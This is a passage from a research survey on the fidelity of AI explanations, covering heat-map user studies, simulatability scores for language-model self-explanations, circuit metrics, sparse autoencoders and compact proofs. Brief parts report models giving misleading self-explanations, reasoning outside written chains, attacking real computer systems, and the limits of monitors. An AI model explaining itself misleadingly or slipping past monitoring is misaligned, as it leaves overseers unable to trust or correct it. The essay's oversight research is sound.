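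They conclude that focusing too heavily on faithfulness seems to make explanations less useful. The data are too limited to support this, because each task compared only six methods, which differed in resolution and noise as well as in fidelity. The deletion score is also a doubtful measure of fidelity, since Picard and colleagues showed that the ranking of methods changes with what replaces the removed pixels. Grad-CAM could have been the most faithful method on huskies without the deletion score showing it. The result is therefore good evidence that developers shouldn't use deletion scores to predict usefulness, but much weaker evidence about fidelity itself.

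Fidelity scores were no lower for the fox maps, so Colin and colleagues looked for another reason those maps failed. They measured each map's complexity by the size of its compressed image file. Simpler maps were clearly more useful for huskies and wolves, but the pattern for leaves was inconclusive. The fox maps were no more complex than the others, so complexity doesn't explain their failure.

Their preferred explanation is that a heat map shows which parts of an image the classifier uses, but not which features of those parts it responds to. Anyone can recognise highlighted snow, but if the map highlights a fox's ear, the classifier might be responding to the ear's length, colour or outline. This ambiguity should matter most when the highlighted parts look alike in both classes. On a scale of visual similarity, the highlighted regions scored 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves, and 0.38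 to 0.41 for the two foxes.

The leaf results fit this account less well. The regions that integrated gradients highlighted in the leaves scored 0.411, about as high as any of the fox scores, but those maps still improved people's predictions significantly. So similarity can't be the whole reason, though the distinction between where and what remains a plausible part of it. If that explanation is right, a better fidelity measure wouldn't have helped with the foxes, because a map could be entirely correct about which pixels mattered and still leave out what people needed to know.

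### Choosing the fidelity in advance

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided the measurement problem by setting the fidelity themselves. They generated jagged curves of 200 points and hid a peak or a valley, 30 points long, in each one. They told 200 people that an AI sorted the curves into two classes, but there was no AI. A hidden peak always put a curve in class A, and a hidden valley always put it in class B. The rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed help to find the one that determined the class.

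To help participants, a heat map highlighted either the right stretch of the curve or a stretch shifted sideways, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants classified 20 more. They could see the heat map throughout, but it didn't reveal the class, because the class didn't depend on where the peak or valley was.

| Share of the map in the right place | Average accuracy | Could describe the rule |
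|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People with perfect maps did much better than people with 70% maps, so fidelity matters. The comparison between perfect and 85% maps was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2. This comparison is important because Baer and colleagues think real explanation methods could plausibly differ in fidelity by about 15 points.

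Even with a perfect map, 28 of 51 people scored below 80%, many of them close to chance. Of the 23 who reached 80%, only 12 could say what the AI's answers depended on. As with the foxes, the map showed people where to look, but they had to work out for themselves that the difference was between a peak and a valley. Some described only the coloured regions and never mentioned the curve.

This experiment is the most direct evidence about fidelity itself, because the maps looked alike in every group and Baer and colleagues knew exactly how wrong each one was. But nobody knows which deletion score would correspond to an 85% overlap, and because every group had a map, the experiment can't show whether a map that is 55% right is worse than none. Baer and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which plainly wrong explanations made people worse at tasks such as identifying birds, but those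 tasks didn't involve predicting a model.

### Rules, weights and examples

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested other kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

In forward tests, students studied 16 examples of the model's behaviour and predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In counterfactual tests, they predicted the model's output for an altered input, first without and then with an explanation of its output for the original input. The change in accuracy measured how much the explanations helped.

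The five methods were LIME, anchors, prototypes, a path of small edits that ends in a different prediction, and a combination of all four. Only two results were clearly positive:

- LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%.
- Prototypes raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 10 points, from an average of 63%.

Even these results need some caution, because Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, testing five methods on two kinds of data in two kinds of test. If no explanation helped at all, about one comparison would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The other results don't show that the methods were useless. Anchors, for instance, gained 5 points on the income data, with a margin of error of nearly 9.

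Colin and colleagues add that students always worked without explanations first, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The students also had to rely on memory, because they couldn't look back at the examples while predicting. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a study design that mixes training and testing to avoid this problem.

Hase and Bansal made students answer every question so that very narrow explanations wouldn't have an advantage. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors, which are rule-based explanations, they let people decline to predict. A rule that covers 5% of cases does well if people answer only when it applies, but it can't help with the other 95% if they must answer every time. Scores on a simulation test that requires every answer therefore depend on an explanation's breadth and simplicity as well as its fidelity, and a low score doesn't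 show which of these was lacking.

### Explanations in real decisions

People who can predict a model don't necessarily make better decisions. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that simulation tests poorly predict success in real tasks because they don't capture what users need to know. An engineer debugging a model may need a highly faithful explanation, while someone making a quick decision may prefer a shorter, slightly less faithful one.

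In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 laypeople judged whether an image classifier's label was right. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heat map or three similar training pictures with the same label. On ordinary ImageNet categories, including some pictures altered to fool the classifier, people were right 72.4% of the time without an explanation, 72.6% with Grad-CAM heat maps and 76.1% with the similar pictures. For dog breeds, the figures were 61.7%, 60.6% and 57.2%.

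One of the heat maps came from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using any information about the classifier. People who used this heat map were right 72.1% of the time on ImageNet, about the same as with Grad-CAM. The information about the classifier that Grad-CAM is meant to provide therefore didn't measurably help people in this task.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) studied three fraud analysts doing their usual work at an online retailer. The analysts reviewed real transactions, 500 under each condition, and could approve, decline or escalate each one. The main outcome was the share of possible revenue the company lost through wrong decisions, counting approved fraud as especially costly.

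| Information shown | Revenue lost | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction details only | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Details and the model's risk score | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| The same, with TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds |
| The same, with LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds |
| The same, with randomly chosen features | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
| The same, with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

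The risk score made analysts faster. Adding explanations didn't significantly change the revenue lost, but TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, two attribution methods for models made of decision trees, slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per decision. Analysts saw the conditions in sequence, so practice could explain part of the difference in speed.

An earlier study with the same three analysts had found that explanations made them more accurate. In that study, half of the transactions were fraudulent, compared with 15% in reality, and every mistake counted equally. The choice of outcome measure matters here too, since the analysts had both the highest accuracy of any condition, 83.2%, and the largest loss of revenue when they used LIME.

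Neither study measured fidelity, so their results can't distinguish unfaithful explanations from faithful ones that didn't help. Explanations may still help people at work, since Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting made radiologists more accurate. But the two studies do show that a developer has to test an explanation on the task it is meant for.

### Defining fidelity as help with prediction

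The experiments so far treat fidelity and its effect on readers as separate properties. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* instead defines fidelity by that effect. Language models explain their own answers to questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. The observer is another language model, called the predictor, which predicts how the first model would answer if one or two facts about the patient were different. It does this first without the explanation and then with it.

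The score is called normalised simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, because they remove 30% of its errors. The same increase from 0.90 to 0.99 is a gain of 0.09/0.10 = 0.90, because there was less room to improve. The gain is negative if explanations make predictions worse.

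The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, though newer models have since replaced most of them. They used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains of 11% to 37%. The average gain was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare.

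Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were "highly misleading", meaning all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was that, with equal numbers on both sides, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved.

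### Whether this closes the gap

If fidelity is scored by how much an explanation helps to predict the model, a faithful explanation is useful by definition. But this score measures usefulness better than truth, since a true explanation scores zero if the predictor had already worked out the information in it.

An explanation can also raise the score while naming the wrong feature, if that feature usually accompanies the one the model uses. The researchers' control experiment shows how much of the gain doesn't depend on access to the model. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

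| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The researchers emphasise the difference, which is statistically clear in every family, and take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the outsider's explanations achieved about 90% of the gain, which is just as important. Models that give the same answer may often do so for similar reasons, so an outsider's explanation could happen to be right. If fidelity concerns a model's actual reasoning, though, only the remaining 2 to 4 percentage points are evidence that the model's own explanation contained information about it that an outsider couldn't have guessed.

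*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses a similar test but interprets the scores more cautiously. According to the paper, a score such as 0.46 is useful for comparing methods that have the same evaluator, but it isn't the share of statements in the explanation that are true. The paper recommends reading the score together with a separate rating of how informative the explanation is.

The other difficulty is that results from language models may not carry over to people. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave a similar task to language models and people. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language model by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15, averaged over explanations from three models. The 28 volunteers saw only GPT-4's explanations, and their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. People and a language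 model answering the same yes-or-no questions agreed only about 60% of the time.

The volunteers did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. Persuasive details sometimes misled them. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous. The sample was too small to measure a modest benefit precisely, but the results give no reason to expect people to gain as much as language models do.

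Algorithms that stand in for human readers can still help researchers choose which explanations to test on people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trains simple algorithms to do the same tasks as human participants, including Hase and Bansal's forward test, and reports that the algorithms did relatively well with the explanations that had helped people. The ranking of explanations can carry over from algorithms to people even if the size of the improvement doesn't.

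Normalised simulatability gain is therefore best understood as a measure of how useful an explanation is to a particular reader for a particular set of questions. Calling it fidelity hides its dependence on the reader and the questions. This matters less when the intended reader is a language model, such as one that monitors another model's explanations for signs of trouble, because the test also uses a language model as the reader. But the score is still an average, and a monitor that misses the 5% to 15% of explanations that are highly misleading could miss the cases that matter most.

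### Why plausibility can't replace fidelity

Fidelity is hard to measure and does not guarantee that an explanation is useful, which makes plausibility, or whether an explanation makes sense to people, an appealing criterion. It is also a common one. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of 181 papers that each proposed an explanation method and tested it numerically. Of these, 68 scored plausibility, more than scored any other criterion.

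Researchers usually score plausibility by having people mark the part of a picture or text they consider important, then measuring how much of it the explanation also highlights. This gives low scores to faithful explanations of bad models. If a classifier identifies a husky by the snow behind it, a map that correctly highlights the snow scores near zero, because people mark the dog. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* traces the mistake to treating human explanations as the correct answer. They are a reasonable standard for what a picture shows, but a classifier may reach its decision differently from a person.

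Plausibility scores also don't predict whether people will make good decisions. Nguyen and colleagues scored heat maps in three ways, each by comparing them with boxes people had drawn around the object. The correlations between these scores and the accuracy of people who used the maps ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. This result is evidence against plausibility, since none of the scores involves comparing the map with the classifier's behaviour. Researchers sometimes mistakenly cite it as evidence against fidelity measures.

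Asking people how good an explanation is doesn't solve the problem, because explanations can raise confidence without improving performance:

- Hase and Bansal found that students' ratings didn't predict how much an explanation helped them in counterfactual tests.
- In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 37% of the people whose maps were only 55% right agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although as a group they were barely better than chance.
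- Amarasinghe and colleagues report that analysts were sure of their decisions more often when they had explanations, by over 10 percentage points, but their decisions were no better.
- Confidence among Hong and Roth's volunteers rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose by two percentage points.

Sun accordingly treats plausibility, usefulness and faithfulness as separate qualities, each of which needs its own test.

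*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* accepts that plausible explanations can help people understand a decision and trust it. But they do this for wrong decisions too. Suppose a classifier is right about 90 pictures out of 100, and all 100 explanations look sensible. The explanations then don't help a reader find the 10 mistakes, and may persuade the reader to accept all 10. Choosing the method with the most plausible explanations makes this more likely.

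The paper suggests that developers instead aim for explanations that look sensible when the model is right and odd when it is wrong, so that an odd explanation serves as a warning. How well this works depends on the model as well as the explanation method. The newsgroup classifier was usually right despite relying on irrelevant words, so a faithful explanation of it would often look odd even when its answer was correct.

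## Fidelity in the study of a network's internal parts

Most of the explanations discussed so far relate a model's outputs to its inputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to work out what a network's internal parts do. For them, a faithful explanation accurately describes how the model reaches its answers. But a description of internal parts can also be perfectly faithful without being useful to anyone.

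### Circuits and their criteria

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers believe is mainly responsible for the network's performance on a particular task. The most studied circuit is in GPT-2, an early language model. The task is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues identified it by hand in 2023.

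To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, which means replacing the activity of those components with other values, and check whether the model still does the task. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the score for this task as

faithfulness = 100% × [F(right name) − F(wrong name)] / [M(right name) − M(wrong name)]

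Here M is the full model's score for a name, and F is the score after the ablation. A result of 100% means that the circuit scores the right name above the wrong one by the same margin as the full model does. A negative result means that it scores the wrong name higher.

The whole network always gets 100%, because nothing is left outside it to ablate and F equals M. Researchers therefore use two more criteria, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe along with faithfulness:

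- Completeness: if researchers remove any set of the circuit's components from both the circuit and the full network, the two should still perform alike.
- Minimality: every component should be needed. For each one, there should be some set of other components whose removal makes this one's removal matter a lot.

The small model s = 0.6·max(x1, x2) + 0.4·x3 shows why completeness is worth checking. Its three features serve as the components, and all are switched on. The circuit {x1, x3} scores 1, the same as the full model, so it is faithful. But if we remove x1 from both, the circuit drops to 0.4 while the model stays at 1, because the model still has x2 as a backup and the circuit does not. Adding x2 makes the circuit complete, and x1 still passes the minimality test because removing it lowers the score once x2 is gone.

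The whole network also passes the completeness test automatically. It fails only minimality, and only if some of its components are irrelevant to the task, as many of a language model's components presumably are. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that the three criteria are in tension and that there may be no circuit that satisfies all of them.

### How the method of removal changes the score

Miller and colleagues list six choices that researchers have to make when they ablate a network, and found that no two of seven earlier studies had made all the same ones. Three of the choices mattered for the GPT-2 circuit:

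- Researchers can ablate whole components or only the connections between them.
- They can replace the activity with its average over similar sentences, or with the activity from one other sentence.
- They can do this at every word position, or only at the positions that the circuit's description specifies.

Wang and colleagues got a score of 87% when they ablated whole components at specific positions, replacing their activity with averages. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they ablated connections instead. The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' claims about the circuit had a median score well over 100%. Ablating at every position lowered the scores, as did using activity from another sentence instead of averages. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%.

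A circuit's fidelity score also depends on the order in which averages and percentages are calculated. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 in one sentence and by 1 in another, while the circuit's margin is 2 in both. Averaging the margins first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged the margins first, which gave the lower figure for their circuit too.

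Miller and colleagues then asked whether one ablation method was right, using tiny networks whose weights a compiler had written from a known program. One network calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x", so it needs to know each character's position. Replacing the activity on a certain connection with zeros destroys the information about position, and the network fails. Swapping in activity from another input preserves that information, because positions are the same in every input. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under the first method but not the second. Three automatic search algorithms had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but all three could recover it perfectly when the search used the same kind of ablation that defined the correct circuit.

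The choice of ablation therefore determines what the circuit has to explain. Researchers can replace activations with zeros if they want the GPT-2 circuit to include the mechanism that predicts a name should come next, or with averages if they take that for granted and want to know how the model picks the right name. This agrees with Shanklin and colleagues' view that evaluators need to say which comparisons an explanation has to get right.

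Even with the method held fixed, the circuit matches the model on average but not on many of the sentences it is supposed to explain. The middle half of the scores for individual sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent.

### Sparse autoencoders

Even a good circuit may be hard to read, because the activity of its components is just a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that rewrites this list as a small number of active features, each of which ideally corresponds to a recognisable concept. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic version:

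h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|hᵢ|

The original activity is x, the features are h, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x from the features. ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, so many features can be inactive at once. Training adjusts the W's and b's to make the loss small.

This loss has the same form as LIME's formula. The reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², measures lost fidelity, the sum of the features penalises complexity, and λ sets the weight of that penalty relative to the error. Researchers usually report simplicity as the number of active features. They often measure fidelity by how much worse the language model predicts the next word when x̂ replaces x. If the model's prediction loss is normally 2, rises to 10 when x is set to zero, and is 2.4 when x̂ replaces x, the autoencoder has recovered (10 − 2.4)/(10 − 2) = 95% of the difference.

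An autoencoder could score perfectly on both criteria and still be useless. Karvonen and colleagues point out that one with infinitely many features could in theory reconstruct everything with a single active feature at a time. It would be a lookup table with a separate entry for each pattern of activity, so every entry would be faithful and simple but not at all broad.

A more common problem is feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so a reader would expect both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature to be active for a pig. But the autoencoder can activate one fewer feature by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead. Someone who looks at the second feature may then wrongly conclude that the network doesn't treat pigs as mammals.

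Counting active features is a crude measure of simplicity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that description length works better. Using it helped researchers avoid splitting features needlessly and gave them a principled way to choose the number of features in an autoencoder.

### Whether better reconstruction brings better results

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight measures, including several meant to reflect practical use. One measure tests whether a single feature is enough to recognise a concept such as positive sentiment. Another, RAVEL, tests whether editing features can make a model treat Paris as a Japanese city while still associating it with the French language.

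Reconstruction was a poor guide to the other results. With fewer than 100 active features, the Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, came fifth of the seven on reconstruction, but it was best on five of the eight measures at the sparsity levels researchers typically use. The oldest design was worst at reconstruction, but with more than 200 active features it was best at recognising concepts from a single feature. Increasing the number of available features from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved reconstruction but made most designs worse at keeping concepts separate. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that a good balance of sparsity and reconstruction is necessary but not sufficient.

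Their practical measures also have problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested some of them on artificial data with 16,384 known features, which made it possible to calculate how closely an autoencoder's features match the true ones. The table shows how well three measures ranked 35 trained autoencoders and a few controls, where a correlation of 1 would mean the same order as the true ranking. Each measure uses only a limited number of an autoencoder's features, and the result depends on that number.

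| Measure | Fewest features | Middle setting | Most features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 features) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (10, 100 or 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal (10, 100 or 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing checks whether a few features are enough to recognise a concept. The other two measures delete features and check whether only the intended concept disappears. Even with 10 features, a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal. On a real language model, scores on both deletion measures got worse during training when 500 features were used, as if an untrained autoencoder were better. Chanin recommends against using them.

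Those are two of the five measures on which Matryoshka had led; the others are sparse probing, RAVEL and a measure of absorption. Chanin found RAVEL's main score very stable from run to run but couldn't check it against known features, and didn't audit the absorption measure. The evidence that reconstruction fails to predict other results is therefore fairly good, but the case for Matryoshka is weaker than it looked.

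One clear advantage of reconstruction is that researchers can measure it reliably. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka autoencoders, three times each, and calculated 34 scores for each. Only seven scores reliably distinguished the four versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction or sparsity. On many of the others, a different version scored best in each round of training.

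Autoencoder features have done poorly in comparisons with simpler tools. Chanin cites studies from 2025 in which logistic regression classified text better than autoencoder features did, and prompting steered a model's behaviour better. In a 2026 study, random features did as well as trained ones on three kinds of test. In another study, researchers trained the same autoencoder more than once on the same data, and only about 30% of the features recurred. If two sets of features reconstruct the same activity equally well, their fidelity scores are no reason to think that only one describes the network's real concepts.

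### Two incompatible mechanisms

The same difficulty can affect a whole explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of two incompatible mechanisms for the same model comes from work on networks that learned to multiply elements of a mathematical group. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed one in 2023, and Dashiell Stander and colleagues proposed the other in 2024.

To help researchers choose in such cases, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collected "explanatory virtues" from four philosophical accounts of science. These are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider three of them the most important for telling good explanations from bad ones:

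- Simplicity.
- Fruitfulness, which is success on data that nobody used to build the explanation.
- Being hard to vary, which means that no small change to the explanation would increase log P(data | explanation) − k, where k is the explanation's complexity.

They then assessed four methods:

| Method | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering (treat similar inputs alike) | Testable; researchers control simplicity through the number of clusters | Often inaccurate; no account of causes |
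| Sparse autoencoders | Reward accuracy and simplicity; one set of features serves every input | Some features barely affect the output, so changing them costs nothing |
| Circuits | Testable by intervention; describe causes | Researchers study each circuit alone and find few general laws |
| Compact proofs | Reward accuracy and simplicity directly | Nobody knows how to apply them to much larger models |

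Ayonrinde and Jaburi also use the virtues to judge a record of every calculation the network performs on an input. Like the complete parameter list, it is entirely accurate but compresses nothing. It also makes no new predictions and treats each input separately, so they call it a valid explanation but not a good one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's ratings are their own judgements, based on a rubric, and apply to methods, not to the two group-multiplication mechanisms. The hard-to-vary test also needs a measure of complexity, and they say the right measure is still an open question. Compact proofs rate highest, but they aren't a direct alternative to the other three methods because they evaluate explanations that researchers have found by other means. Wilson Wu and colleagues, who had pointed out the conflict between the two mechanisms, used compact proofs to study the same group-multiplication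 task.

### Compact proofs

A researcher who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it performs well without testing it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a way to score explanations. The researcher uses the explanation to calculate a number b and proves that

average accuracy of the model ≥ b

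The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to calculate b, the accuracy that the proof guarantees. A shorter proof means a simpler explanation. The tightness of the bound is b divided by the model's true accuracy. Tightness reflects fidelity, because an explanation that is wrong about the model can't support a high guarantee.

Neither a short proof nor a tight bound is worth much alone. Anyone can prove, without any computation, that a model's accuracy is at least zero. Running the model on every input gives a perfectly tight bound but takes no understanding of how the model works.

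Gross and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and they were right 99.92% of the time on average. Each transformer has a single attention head, a component that sets how much weight each number in the input gets. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next number down, so the largest usually dominates what the head then copies.

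An input of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, can take 64⁴ forms, nearly 17 million. A researcher who separates the network into its main paths and uses the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters needs to examine only inputs with at most three different numbers. Using the rest of the mechanism shortens the proof further.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
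|---|---|---|
| No explanation; run every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The network's separate paths | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.31% |
| More of the mechanism | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof is about four million times shorter than the first, but its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The last proof is 16 times shorter than the middle one, and its guarantee is another 25 points lower. The models are equally accurate in every row, so the guarantee falls because of what the explanation leaves out.

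Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding of the mechanism. They also found suggestive evidence that a more faithful account of the mechanism gives a tighter bound for a proof of a given length.

Compact proofs avoid part of the problem that Miller and colleagues found with circuits. The researcher assumes that the parts of the network the explanation doesn't cover take the worst possible values, so nobody can raise the score by choosing a less damaging ablation.

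Because the proof assumes the worst case, its bound can be much too loose. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small errors, each of which moves the output by 1 in an unpredictable direction. Random errors mostly cancel, so the total would typically be about 10, but the proof has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of "structureless" errors as a key obstacle, and it could make the guarantee useless even when the explanation is right about everything important. The bound also depends on the skill of the proof's writer. Without one technical refinement, a proof of about the same length guaranteed only 34.9% instead of 70.2%. A loose bound is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, even though a tight one is strong evidence for it.

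The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes "heuristic explanations", a less strict alternative to formal proof that is meant to overcome its difficulties, and describes a way to score their quality. A companion draft applies the idea to the same maximum-finding network.

### From complete accounts to practical tools

By the end of 2026, two leading groups had moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working directly on problems that matter for developing AI safely.

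A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change in the interpretability team at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The team's main aim had been to understand a network's mechanisms fully by splitting it into interpretable components and describing how they interact. That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

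Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the old aim. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Some models have also misbehaved seriously, for example by attacking real computer systems, and investigators want to know what caused those actions.

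The tools for studying a network's internal parts are meant to give partial explanations. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, for instance, reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its calculations. It averages many slopes to do this, some of which are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar patterns of activity, calculates the slopes for each group separately and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

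Some researchers judge a lens by how reliably it reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country where a certain river rises might first have to identify the country, and a good lens should reveal that step. This is still a test of fidelity, but it covers only the concepts the evaluator knows to look for. A lens could pass while missing most of what the network is doing, which may be acceptable to an investigator with one specific question.

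It is riskier for a monitor that has to catch misbehaviour nobody has thought of. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now monitors its models in production with systems based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but that the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
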